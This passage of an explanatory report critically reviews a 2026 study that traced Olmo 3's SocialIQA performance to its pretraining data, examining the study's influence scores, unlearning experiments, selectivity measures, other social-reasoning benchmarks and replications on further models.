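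The two columns of *p*-values treat the seeds differently. The first comes from a Wilcoxon test, which ranks all 72 differences by size and compares the ranks of the positive and negative ones. This test treats the pairs as independent, but the three pairs for each topic are largely repeats of one experiment. The team did not measure how the result would vary with other samples of documents, so the seeds mainly capture variation in the training process. The second column comes from a *t*-test on one average per topic, which is fairer. The SocialIQA result is still significant on this test, but its *p*-value rises from 0.00001 to 0.022. The MMLU STEM result is not significant on the *t*-test.

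The tests checked only for extra damage, so the high *p*-values for ARC-Challenge do not rule out an effect in the opposite direction. Across the 24 topics, the average difference is 0.56 standard deviations for SocialIQA and −0.51 for ARC-Challenge. The reversed effect is therefore nearly as consistent as the positive one, although it is much smaller in points. Something other than the documents' relevance to science must have caused it. The influential documents may have been easier to forget, in which case unlearning would have stopped earlier and done less general harm.

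The same kind of difference could affect SocialIQA. The team matched the runs in each pair by the stopping rule, so their step counts could differ. HCAI-Lab also stored the last regular save before the threshold, and saves were 200 steps apart. If the team scored those versions, one model in a pair could have forgotten noticeably more than the other. Comparing the damage after equal numbers of steps, as well as at equal levels of forgetting, would show whether this matters.

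The size of the control is also uncertain. The June version of the paper states that the random sets were as large as the influential ones, but HCAI-Lab's later page gives 1,000 random documents against 200 influential ones. The page presents the larger control as a tougher comparison, which it probably is if forgetting more text does more harm. However, a program repeats each document more often when it goes through 200 than when it goes through 1,000, so forgetting the smaller set could do more damage whatever the set contains.

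Influence-targeted unlearning clearly did more damage than the random control on only one of the four tests, SocialIQA, so Matlin and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that it "usually" does. The SocialIQA result is still good evidence that the influence scores contain some real information. The team had warned that scores for single documents are noisy, but if they were pure noise, unlearning the top 200 documents would have done no more damage than unlearning a random 200.

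### Which claim the experiment tests

The main unlearning comparison covers all 24 topics, including those with little influence on SocialIQA, and uses documents chosen individually within each topic. The project page by Matlin and colleagues instead describes the experiment as unlearning the regions of the corpus that attribution had flagged. The comparison tests whether the attribution scores can distinguish important documents about a topic such as transport from other documents about the same topic. The study's central claim, that text about literature or social life matters more to social reasoning than text about transport does, is not tested by this comparison.

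The comparison also didn't control for format. The influential and random documents shared a topic, but the top 200 on health might be mostly forum threads while the random 200 were mostly articles. If so, unlearning any 200 health threads might have done the same damage. Comparing influential documents with random ones from the same bin would settle this, but the team left unlearning by bin to future work.

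Another series of runs tested the topics more directly by making the model forget 2,000 random documents from each topic in turn. Forgetting Education & Jobs documents lowered scores the most on average, by 2.7 points on SocialIQA, 2.6 on MMLU Social Sciences and 1.0 on each of the STEM tests. But the largest drop on MMLU STEM, 1.3 points, came from forgetting text about religion, which is hard to explain by what those documents teach.

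The team also had the model forget random documents from the whole corpus. On SocialIQA and the two MMLU tests, this hurt performance about as much as forgetting a typical single topic, or slightly more. On ARC-Challenge, it hurt performance more than forgetting most topics did. The topic of the forgotten text therefore made only a modest difference, so these runs provide little support for the map of topics.

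If influence scores predict damage well, making the model forget sets of documents with higher scores should do more damage. The team plotted damage against influence and found the clearest relationship for MMLU Social Sciences, where there was no reliable effect in the paired comparison. They treat the plot as a diagnostic rather than as evidence for a separate claim.

#### The literature result

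When Olmo 3 unlearned the most influential documents about literature, its SocialIQA score fell further than when it unlearned random documents about literature. Ai2's article and the paper's abstract both use literature as their example.

Literature is a natural choice because it contains the bin with the highest influence on SocialIQA. But a single topic provides only three pairs, one for each seed. Even if all three favoured the influential documents, a one-sided Wilcoxon test couldn't give a *p*-value below (1/2)³ = 0.125. The statistical evidence comes from the 24 topics together, and the literature result only illustrates it.

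The forgotten documents were also an unusual selection. They were the top 200 of over 200,000 documents about literature in the working set, or fewer than one in a thousand. As with the customer support bin, someone would have to read them to find out what they have in common.

### Did the damage hit the right test?

Forgetting might lower a SocialIQA score by making the model worse at everything. To check, Matlin and colleagues calculated selectivity, which is the damage to the intended test divided by the average damage to the other three, ignoring signs:

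selectivity = |damage to target| / mean |damage to the other three|

If the SocialIQA score falls by 4 points and the other three scores fall by 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the average drop for the others is 0.4 and the selectivity is 10. A value of 1 means that the target score fell by the same amount as the other scores did on average.

The team compared several ways to choose about 200 documents. For SocialIQA, the topic with the highest attribution was Literature.

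| Documents forgotten | Selectivity for SocialIQA |
|---|---|
| Most influential, from Literature | 8.63 |
| Random, from Literature | 11.58 |
| Most influential, from any topic | 14.37 |

All three are high, but the team's own method, which combines influence with topic, came last. Forgetting random literature was more selective than forgetting influential literature. This is compatible with Ai2's account, because forgetting the influential documents could have hurt SocialIQA scores more while increasing the damage to other tests by an even larger proportion. For example, if it increased the damage to SocialIQA by half, it must have roughly doubled the average damage elsewhere, since 1.5 × 11.58/8.63 is about 2.

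Forgetting the random documents, which were chosen without an influence score, hurt SocialIQA over 11 times as much as the other tests on average. SocialIQA seems to fall whatever the model forgets. A separate set of runs supports this, in which the team made the model forget 25 sets of documents chosen for their influence on ARC-Challenge. ARC-Challenge fell by an average of 0.29 points, within the range of chance, while SocialIQA fell by 1.84. When the team chose documents for the easier ARC questions, or for both kinds together, SocialIQA fell by 2.06 and 1.89 points, again far more than the intended test.

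One possible reason is that performance on SocialIQA depends on something fragile, such as sensitivity to informal phrasing, which almost any unlearning disturbs. Small differences in how much two models had forgotten would then also affect SocialIQA scores most, which could account for some of the 1.6 points of extra damage.

The starting score may also be wrong for this purpose. The three published SocialIQA differences, 1.60, 1.30 and 2.20 points, are all whole tenths of a point, as expected if the team scored each model on 1,000 questions. But the full baseline is 80.334%, which is impossible with 1,000 questions, so it may come from a different set. If the unmodified model would score 79% on the questions used after unlearning, every SocialIQA damage figure would be 1.3 points too high, and the test would look fragile even if it were not. This is an inference from rounding, but testing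 the unmodified model on the same questions would settle it. The paired differences would not change either way.

#### The pilot comparisons

The selectivity results for SocialIQA look better in other comparisons. Each ratio below divides the selectivity of the team's method, which uses the most influential documents from one topic, by the selectivity of the alternative, which uses the most influential documents from any topic. A ratio above 1 favours the team's method.

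| Documents forgotten | How the team chose the topic | Ratio for SocialIQA |
|---|---|---|
| About 200 | Highest attribution | 0.60 |
| 200, repeated with several seeds | Highest attribution | 1.33 ± 0.44 |
| 2,000 | Highest attribution | 1.99 |
| About 2,000, one seed | Best of three in a pilot | 1.43 |
| 200, three seeds | Best of three in a pilot | 2.17 ± 0.61 |

The first three rows cover nearly the same question, but their results fall on both sides of 1. For the third, the team predicted the rival recipe's result from the damage each topic had caused separately, without running the recipe itself.

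For the pilot comparisons, the team tried unlearning on three promising topics and kept the one with the most selective result. This is a reasonable way to find a recipe that works, but it gives the team's recipe three tries to its rival's one. If the team used the same runs to choose the topic and report the result, luck would tend to raise the ratio. The team's figures for ARC-Challenge show this risk. Unlearning had no clear effect on that test, yet picking the best topic with hindsight gave a ratio of 4.85.

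SocialIQA was the only test that did well in both pilots. MMLU STEM scored 0.62 with the larger sets and 1.45 with the smaller ones. MMLU Social Sciences scored 0.77 and 0.15, respectively, and ARC-Challenge scored 0.82 and 0.87. Matlin and colleagues describe the selectivity evidence as mixed.

A better control would use models the team has already trained. For every topic, the team made separate forget sets for each benchmark. It could compare how much SocialIQA performance drops after a model forgets the documents most influential for SocialIQA with the drop after it forgets those most influential for MMLU STEM. Both sets would have high influence scores and come from the same topic, so this would control for anything that makes influential documents unusual in general. If forgetting the first set still did more damage to SocialIQA, the case for a specific link would be much stronger.

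### Is the evidence causal?

Matlin and colleagues describe their result as "partial causal validation", while Ai2's article calls the experiment a causal test of what happens if researchers delete the data. The experiment is causal in the sense that both models in a pair start from the same weights, so the choice of forget set, along with any difference in the procedure, caused the difference between their scores. But the study is about where Olmo 3's ability came from, and the relevant comparison for that question is with a model that was never trained on the documents.

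A language model that has never seen a particular advice thread can still guess much of its wording from the English it has learned. But the team continued unlearning until the model predicted the threads as badly as scrambled text, which is much worse than a model that had never seen them would do. Unlearning to this point can also damage anything else that uses the same weights.

The 200 unlearned documents make up about one in six million of the distinct documents in the corpus. Leaving them out of pretraining would almost certainly not change the model's SocialIQA score measurably, yet unlearning them can lower it by whole percentage points. The drop therefore cannot represent what the model originally learned from them. At most, it shows that predicting those documents and answering SocialIQA questions depend on some of the same weights.

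Influence scores measure something very similar. For a small unlearning step of size *η* away from a document *x*, the change in the log-probability of the correct answer to a query *q* is approximately:

change ≈ −*η* · *g*(*q*)ᵀ *g*(*x*)

The influence score is a corrected version of the same dot product, so a step away from a high-scoring document should, almost by definition, make the correct answer less probable. The experiment tests whether this prediction still holds after many steps, with a different set of weights, and when the outcome is accuracy rather than probability. On three of the four tests, it did not clearly hold. Even success on all four would not show that the documents had taught the model anything, because the same calculation applies to text the model has never seen.

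A simple check would be to collect forum threads written after Ai2 assembled the corpus, compute their influence scores, and make the model forget the highest-scoring ones. If this lowered the model's SocialIQA score as much as forgetting threads from the training data did, the experiment would show which kinds of text the model processes similarly to the test, but not which ones produced the ability.

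#### Hidden or removed

It is also uncertain whether unlearning removes an ability or only suppresses it. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]* describes hundreds of small experiments with many methods. Nearly all of them made the model predict the forget set badly, but a little further training usually restored its accuracy. The researchers conclude that most methods hide abilities without removing them.

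The Georgia Tech team could test for this by briefly training its unlearned models on unrelated text, such as recipes or software manuals. If the SocialIQA scores recovered, unlearning had probably disturbed how the model expresses its answers and left its social reasoning intact. That outcome is quite likely because social reasoning has so many sources. Ai2's *Machine unlearning with Olmo*, which describes a separate study on an earlier Olmo model, reports that knowledge appearing often in the training data was harder to erase and that different ways of measuring the side effects gave conflicting results.

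Other unlearning methods might produce a model closer to one that was never trained on the text. *Model State Arithmetic for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes a method that uses checkpoints saved during pretraining to estimate and undo the effect of particular data. It outperformed existing methods on several benchmarks. Ai2 has released these checkpoints for Olmo 3, so researchers could repeat the comparison with this method. If SocialIQA scores again fell the most, the result would be less likely to depend on quirks of NGDiff.

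#### Overlapping questions

Researchers normally use one set of questions to choose the documents and another to measure how much unlearning them harms the model. Otherwise, the chosen documents may relate only to those particular questions, for instance because a web page contains some of them. Matlin and colleagues evaluated the unlearned models on the same four benchmarks they had used for attribution, and they describe no separate set of questions for scoring.

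For ARC-Challenge, the queries and the scored questions are almost certainly the same. The team used 1,172 queries, and the baseline of 83.447% equals 978 correct answers out of 1,172. The team's evaluation records, *OLMES Evaluations*, also include an ARC question from the test portion. For SocialIQA, the overlap is unclear. The 10,000 queries came from the training portion, and the rounding of the results suggests that the team scored about 1,000 questions, which could come from that portion or another.

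Overlap is probably not the main explanation for the SocialIQA result. The team ranked documents by their average influence over 10,000 questions, so a few accidental matches would hardly affect the ranking. ARC-Challenge has far fewer queries, so matches should affect its ranking more, yet forgetting its influential documents did no extra damage. The team could still rule out overlap with little extra work by choosing documents with half of the SocialIQA questions and scoring the models on the other half.

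#### Removing the data and retraining

The researchers acknowledge some limits, but these are narrower than some of the objections above. They say unlearning shows that a region of the corpus supports a test in aggregate, but doesn't identify individual documents as causes or explain how the text shaped the model. Even that aggregate claim assumes that unlearning is a fair substitute for leaving the data out of training.

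Researchers tested that assumption more directly, at a later stage of training, in the Alignment Forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They fine-tuned a version of Olmo 3 7B on example replies and chose several behaviours it had picked up. They then used attribution to find the examples that seemed most responsible, removed them and retrained the model. This generally worked no better than removing random examples, whichever attribution method they used, although filtering did seem to work for narrower kinds of fine-tuning.

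Those experiments concern behaviours learned in fine-tuning, so they do not contradict the SocialIQA result. But like Google DeepMind's experiments, they show that a model may learn a behaviour without the examples that seem most responsible for it. Only retraining small models without the threads about social life would show whether that also holds for social reasoning.

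## Other tests of social reasoning

Ai2's article counts everyday moral choices as part of social reasoning, but the result it reports is based on SocialIQA, which has no type of question specifically about moral choices or beliefs. If Olmo 3 learned to reason about people mainly from certain kinds of text, the same kinds should also help it on other social tests. The Georgia Tech team computed influence scores for about a dozen more of these tests and ran one forgetting experiment on a test of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. Most of the new influence profiles look more like those of the science tests than like SocialIQA's, but forgetting text about social life seemed to harm the model's understanding of people.

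### Which tests the model can do

Matlin and colleagues first checked whether Olmo 3 did better than guessing on each test, because otherwise there would be no ability to trace to its training data. They calculated a 95% interval around each accuracy and compared it with the score expected from guessing, which depends on the number of options. Olmo 3 beat chance by a wide margin on six tests, which became the main group. The team gave less weight to tests with small margins, few questions or restrictive licences.

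| Test | What it asks | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main group** | | | |
| BBQ | Questions about members of social groups, to detect stereotyping | 71.9% | 33.3% |
| PUB, without two parts | What a speaker means beyond the literal words | 67.1% | 44.2% |
| ToMBench | Beliefs, intentions, hints and social blunders in short stories | 64.1% | 33.3% |
| Disambiguation QA | Whom a pronoun refers to | 63.6% | 33.2% |
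| MMLU moral and humanities | Exam questions on ethics and related subjects | 53.3% | 25.0% |
| NegotiationToM | What people in a negotiation want and believe | 43.0% | 20.0% |
| **Less weight** | | | |
| SimpleToM, mental state | Whether a person knows a hidden fact | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| MoralExceptQA | Whether someone may break a rule in an unusual case | 63.5% | 50.0% |
| ETHICS, without justice | Whether conduct is morally acceptable | 56.6% | 50.0% |
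| MORABLES | Which moral fits a fable | 26.0% | 20.0% |
| **Failed** | | | |
| SimpleToM, behaviour | What the person will do next | 49.3% | 50.0% |
| SimpleToM, judgement | Whether what the person did was reasonable | 45.6% | 50.0% |
| ETHICS, justice | Whether a claim about fair treatment is reasonable | 42.6% | 50.0% |

SimpleToM shows why the rule is useful. In a typical story, a shopper takes a can to the till, unaware that the food inside is mouldy. Olmo 3 is fairly good at telling whether such a person knows the hidden fact, but it predicts what they will do no better than chance. Averaging the three kinds of question gives 54.5%, which would have passed the test and hidden the failures on two of them, so the team treated each kind separately.

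Some scores are reliably below chance, which guessing cannot explain. On the judgement questions, the model may be judging the shopper by what the reader knows, or it may prefer one of the two answers. The two parts that the team removed from PUB also scored below chance, at 15.2% and 13.1% against 20% for guessing. PUB would have passed even with those parts included, with a score of about 57% against 40% for guessing.

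The rule is less clear for small tests. The interval for Causal Judgment, the team's cautionary case, runs from 49.5% to 63.6%, which just includes chance. The team counts Snarks, the sarcasm test, as supporting evidence. Accuracy on its 178 questions was 57.9%, with no published interval, but the same formula gives about 50.5% to 64.9%, which just excludes chance.

A test that passes is also not necessarily a good measure of social reasoning. In half of BBQ's questions, the text does not contain the answer, and the correct response is that nobody can tell. BBQ therefore measures reading comprehension and a willingness not to guess about people based on their group. Olmo 3 gets 54.1% of the unanswerable questions right and 89.6% of the others, and its overall bias scores are close to zero. Disambiguation QA depends on grammar as well as on common sense about people. ToMBench, NegotiationToM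 and PUB come closest to what SocialIQA is supposed to test.

### What text supports them

Customer support pages about literature, SocialIQA's top bin, have a positive score on all six main tests. This is the best evidence that the SocialIQA finding extends to other social tests. Most of the other top-ranked text for those tests is technical or formal. The counts below come from comparing the paper's lists of top 20 bins.

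| Main test | Conversational or personal bins | Bins shared with SocialIQA | Bins shared with MMLU STEM | Rank of customer support about literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMBench | 1 | 9 | 16 | 4 |
| NegotiationToM | 2 | 7 | 14 | below 20 |
| PUB | 2 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| BBQ | 2 | 8 | 14 | 5 |
| MMLU moral and humanities | 1 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Disambiguation QA | 0 | 5 | 15 | below 20 |

All six tests share more of their top bins with MMLU STEM than with SocialIQA. ToMBench is a broad test of theory of mind, yet 16 of its top 20 bins are also in the top 20 for science and mathematics exams. The bin of question-and-answer threads about social life has the most obvious connection to social reasoning, but among the tests the team listed, it is in the top 20 only for SocialIQA.

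The team also looked for bins that supported as many social tests as possible. It listed eight that had positive scores on all 12 tests compared, which included SocialIQA and MMLU Social Sciences. These bins contain documentation, legal notices, academic writing, tables and listings. Documentation about politics has the highest average z-score on the social tests, +3.47, but it averages slightly higher, +3.57, on ARC-Challenge and MMLU STEM. Academic writing about science and technology averages +1.99 on the social tests and +2.89 on those two. Matlin and colleagues therefore describe such text as broadly supportive rather than specifically social.

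Customer support about literature is excluded from that list because it is suppressive for MMLU Social Sciences. It averages +4.69 on the six main tests and −3.84 on ARC-Challenge and MMLU STEM, so its scores do differ between social and science tests. But its scores on the six vary a lot, with a standard deviation of 4.22. Documentation about politics has almost the same average, +4.55, but a standard deviation of only 1.31.

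The literature bin ranks first for MMLU's moral and humanities questions but is strongly suppressive for the benchmark's social science and STEM questions. All three groups use the same multiple-choice layout, so the layout cannot explain the difference. MMLU's moral subjects include short first-person stories in which the test-taker decides whether the narrator did something wrong. The bin may help with everyday stories about people, because of either their content or their informal style.

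Other results make a social explanation less convincing. The same bin ranks first for the justice questions in ETHICS, on which the model does worse than guessing. A document can push a model towards correct answers without enabling it to reach them, so a high influence rank does not prove that the model has the ability being tested.

Customer support pages about history are harder to reconcile with the idea that conversation helps. They are also short, rich in dialogue and higher than average in social language, yet they are suppressive for all six main tests, with an average score of −9.26. Question-and-answer threads about travel are also suppressive for all six, with an average of −4.96. If conversational help pages taught a model about people, two such similar bins should not have large, opposite scores. Something more specific about the pages must matter, perhaps the subjects of the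 questions or the templates of a few websites.

The vocabulary of the top bins follows the same pattern. Across the six main tests, social language in the top 20 bins averages 0.42 standard deviations below the working set's mean, and emotional language 0.51 below. Social language is 0.57 below the mean for ARC-Challenge and the two original MMLU tests combined, but 0.13 above it for SocialIQA.

Matlin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the attribution contrast "holds across a wider held-out probe suite". The lists of top bins support that claim only for the literature bin. HCAI-Lab's later data page mentions a figure that adds nine of these social tests. The page still describes SocialIQA as the outlier, but gives no correlations for the nine. If SocialIQA's profile differs from those of other social tests as well as the science tests, its differences from the science tests may have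 little to do with social reasoning.

A few other tests resemble SocialIQA. Half of the top 20 bins for MoralExceptQA are conversational or personal, but that test has only 148 questions. For the SimpleToM questions about behaviour and judgement, 12 of the top 20 bins are conversational or personal, though the model failed those questions. For Snarks, the team reports that question-and-answer threads and text about social life are supportive overall, as they are for SocialIQA, but warns that the profile is noisy.

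#### The same test with two profiles

The paper lists the top 20 bins for Causal Judgment twice, and only one bin, customer support about literature, is on both lists. In the list given with the commonsense tests that the team ran with the instruct model, 16 bins are conversation, personal writing, transcripts or news. In the list given with the wider social tests, 18 are documentation, academic writing, legal notices or tables.

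The paper does not explain the difference. The team probably prepared the questions differently for the two runs, since it scored the wider tests by asking for direct answers and kept separate sets of queries that included worked reasoning. Whatever the reason, a test of causes and intentions cannot depend mainly on conversation in one run and on manuals in another, so at least one of these profiles must reflect how the team posed the questions more than the ability needed to answer them.

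This weakens the case both for and against SocialIQA's finding. The wider tests may all favour documentation because of how the team prepared them, and ToMBench might have looked more like SocialIQA if the team had prepared its questions the way it prepared SocialIQA's. The team could check this by computing new profiles for SocialIQA, ToMBench and ARC-Challenge with one prompt layout and then with the other.

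Some individual documents recur across tests, which also suggests that something generic affects the scores. The team found one tutorial on an adult topic that strongly supported six tests, including those on pronouns, negotiation and the morals of fables. A legal notice about finance strongly supported four. It seems unlikely that either document could teach anything about people that would help with so many different tasks. The team uses this list to find documents worth inspecting and draws no conclusions from it.

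### Forgetting text about social life

For ToMBench, in addition to computing influence scores, the team applied the same unlearning method as before to text on each of the 24 topics in turn. It then tested the model on three kinds of question that psychologists use to study social understanding. Hinting questions ask what someone means by an indirect remark. Faux pas questions ask whether a person has said something awkward without realising it. Strange stories ask why someone says something that is not literally true, such as a white lie or a joke.

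After the model forgot text about social life, its accuracy on these questions fell 24.4 percentage points more than in a control run (95% interval, 10.8 to 38.0). Forgetting text about science and technology changed the score by 0.8 points, which is within the range of chance. Forgetting text about social life had no clear effect on simple false-belief questions, which typically ask where a person will look for an object that someone else moved in their absence.

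This pattern makes sense because stories about families and friends should contain many hints, blunders and white lies, whereas tracking who saw an object move requires little knowledge of social customs. This experiment also tests whether one topic matters more than another, which the main unlearning comparison does not.

Social Life also had by far the largest drop of any topic, with a z-score of −4.4. If the team included all 24 topics in the average and standard deviation, the largest possible z-score in either direction is about 4.7, which requires the other 23 topics to have identical effects. In that case, the other topics' effects must have been close together compared with their distance from Social Life's.

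The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. The result combines three kinds of question with three random seeds, and eight of the nine combinations showed a drop. If rises and falls were equally likely, the probability of at least eight going the same way would be:

*p* = 2 × (9 + 1)/2⁹ = 20/512 = 0.039

This calculation treats the nine results as independent. But if the team scored each unlearned model on all three kinds of question, the nine results come from only three models. A model damaged by an unlucky run would probably do badly on all three kinds, so one bad run would produce three drops. If each model's scores were averaged, even three drops out of three would give a *p*-value of 0.25. The team checked that the overall result did not depend on any one kind of question, but addressing this problem would take more seeds.

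The size of the drop also depends on the scoring rule. It was 24.4 points in what the paper calls unconditional accuracy, but 12.3 points on the test's primary measure. In OLMES, unconditional accuracy usually means comparing an answer's probability after the question with its probability without the question, so that common phrases get no advantage. Matlin and colleagues add that the base model's scores on several parts of ToMBench were saturated, which makes those parts less sensitive to change. If the false-belief questions were among them, the lack of an effect there would be less informative.

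The minus sign in the published value, −0.244, is also confusing. Elsewhere in the paper, positive numbers mean damage, and the formula for this experiment uses the same symbol for damage. By that convention, −0.244 would mean that forgetting text about social life did less harm than the control. But the text describes the value as a loss of accuracy, so the team probably recorded the change in accuracy, which is negative for a loss. The accuracies before and after unlearning would settle the question.

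If the drop is real, it is good evidence of a link between text about social life and some kinds of social understanding, but it doesn't support the influence scores. The team ranked the 24 topics by their influence on these later tests and again by how much damage forgetting them did, and the correlation between the two rankings was about zero. Forgetting Social Life did the most damage, but the topic was only in the middle of the influence ranking. A developer who used influence scores to find the text that matters for hints and faux pas would have overlooked it.

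The two methods can give different results because unlearning changes the model far more than the tiny step that influence scores describe, and because only the influence scores involved the instruct model. The experiment cannot show which method better reflects what Olmo 3 learned during training. Matlin and colleagues base their claim about theory of mind on the unlearning results alone.

### What SocialIQA measures

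In 2022, four years before the Georgia Tech study, Maarten Sap, the lead author of the SocialIQA benchmark, and his colleagues reported that GPT-3 answered only 55% of the benchmark's questions correctly. They argued that models of that time lacked basic social intelligence. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, a 2024 paper by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, tested models on a wider range of theory-of-mind tasks and found that their successes were often fragile and relied partly on superficial cues. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

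Those results describe older models. Olmo 3 7B is small by current standards, yet its base version scores within about seven points of people on SocialIQA. Models can now do well on the test, but it is unclear what that shows. Olmo 3's results on SimpleToM are a reason for caution. On SocialIQA, it can usually choose what Alex will do after spilling food on the floor, but on SimpleToM it cannot predict what a shopper will do when she does not know her food is mouldy.

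Alex can see the mess, so knowing what people normally do after a spill is enough to answer the question. To predict the shopper's behaviour, a model has to separate what she knows from what the reader knows, then work out how her ignorance will affect her actions. SocialIQA contains many questions like the one about Alex. A bin that supports it may therefore teach a model about common reactions and motives without teaching it to reason about someone who is mistaken about the situation.

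Muchovej, Royka and colleagues make a similar distinction in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026). They argue that success on social benchmarks does not show that a model has a causal account of how mental states lead to behaviour. They therefore test whether a model's answers fit together, stay consistent and hold across domains, even if its account of people differs from a human one. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did not meet this standard. SimpleToM tests part of the same idea, since a model with a consistent account should be able to predict what a person will do from what that person knows.

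Other researchers have used games instead of fixed questions. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) used Avalon, a game in which players have secret roles and must work out who is on which side. The largest reasoning models played well but needed a lot of computation during the game, and smaller versions trained to imitate them played much worse. The researchers then built an agent in which a probabilistic model estimated the other players' hidden roles and a language model handled the conversation. The agent won 67% of its games against people in a controlled study.

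That result also shows the limits of judging social reasoning by who wins, because another program did much of the work of inferring the other players' roles for the agent's language model. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, addresses this problem with a benchmark based on Among Us, a game in which hidden impostors try to avoid detection. The benchmark covers 21 families of models and more than 8,700 games. It records the agents' beliefs at fixed points during meetings and measures detection, deception and influence separately from winning, since an agent can win without deceiving anybody.

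Games are closer than SocialIQA to how people use social reasoning, because players have to revise their beliefs as others speak and act. They are harder to combine with training-data attribution, which needs a specific correct answer, because a whole game doesn't have one. However, the game software stores the correct answer to one question, who the impostor is. Researchers could save the conversation up to a meeting, use that question as a query and trace the correct name to Olmo 3's training data.

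## Other models and other studies of where abilities come from

The Georgia Tech findings come from one model, Olmo 3, and one corpus, Dolma 3, so they could reflect a peculiarity of either. The team has since repeated its forgetting experiment on two other models with public training data but has released few details. Other researchers have studied the origins of reasoning by tracing a model's answers to single questions back to its training data, by testing a model at many points during its training, and by tracing unwanted behaviour to examples that developers used after pretraining.

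### Two more models

The two models, Comma v0.1 7B and DCLM-Baseline-7B, are about the same size as Olmo 3 7B. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues trained Comma on the Common Pile, a collection of public domain and openly licensed text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes its 30 sources, which include research papers, code, books, encyclopedias, educational materials and audio transcripts. Comma is competitive with Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained on unlicensed text with similar computing budgets. The Georgia Tech team used the version of Comma trained on two trillion tokens, about a third as many as in Olmo 3's mix. DCLM-Baseline was trained on filtered web pages from Common Crawl, which also supplied about three-quarters of Dolma 3.

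Comma is the harder test of the two. Few help pages or personal blogs carry an open licence, so Comma's training data probably contained much less of the conversational text that scored high for SocialIQA in Dolma 3.

The first version of *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) mentioned the Common Pile models as suitable for this kind of study but reported results only for Olmo 3. Matlin and colleagues then listed on their project page three Olmo 3 results to check against each model's own corpus: SocialIQA's distinct influence profile, the opposite effects of customer support pages about literature, and the extra damage from forgetting influential documents.

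The abstract of 3 August reported that the selective damage occurred in both models, but that the map of influential text was specific to each corpus. Ai2's article of 21 August describes only the work on Olmo 3. The abstract for the 28 September version mentions neither model.

The size of the effect on either model is not public. Before the August version, the project page listed both repeats as in progress. HCAI-Lab's page describes them as the forgetting test "repeated end-to-end" and assigns them to two appendices, but gives no results. It links to benchmark evaluations for both models and, for DCLM, also to the document labels and a working sample. It lists no influence scores or unlearned models for either, so outsiders cannot check the claim as they can for Olmo 3.

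Without the numbers, it is also hard to tell what "selective" means. On Olmo 3, only SocialIQA clearly suffered extra damage. If the same was true on Comma and DCLM, the cause may be something about SocialIQA, such as sensitivity to almost any unlearning. If the damage matched the influence scores on all four tests, the scores would be better guides there than they were on Olmo 3.

If the map changed with the corpus, the study's main finding, that conversational text has an unusually strong influence on SocialIQA, would describe Dolma 3 in particular, and a developer with different data could not rely on it. The map could change for several reasons. A model may learn about people from whatever text describes them, so Comma might learn from books and transcripts what Olmo 3 learned partly from forum threads. The same label may also cover different pages in different corpora. For example, customer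 support about literature is a tiny bin in Dolma 3, and a few different websites could change its contents completely. The scores for such bins may also partly reflect noise and page templates, which would vary between corpora.

DCLM could help separate these explanations because its web pages come from the same archive as most of Dolma 3. The larger bins in the two corpora should contain similar text, so large differences in their scores would more likely come from the models or the method. The team could also score the same sample of documents with all three models, which would rule out the documents as a cause of any differences.

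Success on more models would not settle whether forgetting is a good substitute for leaving text out of training. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, a November 2026 paper that cites the Georgia Tech study, points out that unlearning can also leave gaps in related knowledge. It concludes that neither attribution on a single benchmark nor an unlearning test shows that giving a model more of the influential text would help.

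### Facts and procedures

The Georgia Tech team borrowed part of its method from *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), by Laura Ruis and colleagues. Ruis's team wanted to know whether a model that solves a simple mathematical problem has found the answer in its training data or learned how to work it out. They estimated how five million pretraining documents influenced the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. The models answered some questions about facts and others that required a calculation, such as finding the slope of a line through two points.

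For the factual questions, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the calculations, they hardly ever contained the answer. They tended instead to show a procedure, such as a formula for the slope or code that computes it. Documents that influenced one slope problem also tended to influence others with different numbers, which suggests that the model had learned a general method. Each document mattered less for the calculations than for the facts, so the models seem to have relied on many documents for the method and on few for any one fact.

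Matlin and colleagues present their work as an extension of this finding. Both studies find that a type of reasoning and a type of knowledge draw on different text, even when one might expect them to overlap. An advice thread could also help a model with social reasoning in the way a worked example helps it with slopes. A reader who replies to explain why a sister feels hurt, and what kind of apology might help, shows the steps from a situation to a feeling to an action. This is a hypothesis, since Ruis and colleagues studied only mathematics, but it would explain why threads about social life can help a model answer questions about people the threads never mention.

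The results for science fit less well. If reasoning and factual recall generally drew on different kinds of documents, ARC-Challenge's profile should differ from those of the two MMLU tests. In Olmo 3 the profiles are very similar, probably because ARC-Challenge depends heavily on facts, whereas a slope problem includes every fact needed to solve it. The conflict may therefore have more to do with which tasks are labeled "reasoning" than with how models learn.

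The two studies also measure different things. Ruis and colleagues ranked documents for each question, but the Georgia Tech team averaged over all the questions in a benchmark. Averaging gives little weight to documents that matter for only one fact. Suppose a page about the Federal Reserve scores 0.5 on one of the 3,077 questions in MMLU Social Sciences and zero on the rest. Its average is 0.5/3,077, or about 0.00016. A manual that scores 0.01 on every question averages 0.01, about 60 times as high. The manual would dominate the benchmark's profile even if the model had learned every answer from pages like the one about the Federal Reserve.

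This could be one reason documentation and legal notices rank so high on the knowledge tests. An average over thousands of unrelated facts favours text that helps a little with all of them, perhaps through its formal style. It also means that the study's claim about SocialIQA's evenly spread support differs from the finding that reasoning draws on many documents, because the claim is about spread over 576 categories rather than over single documents.

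Researchers could use the Georgia Tech team's saved gradients to rank the working set separately for each of 100 SocialIQA questions about motives and 100 MMLU questions about unrelated facts, then measure how well the rankings agree within each group. If Olmo 3 has learned something general about motives, the rankings for the SocialIQA questions should agree much more than those for the MMLU questions, even after correcting for the style that SocialIQA questions share.

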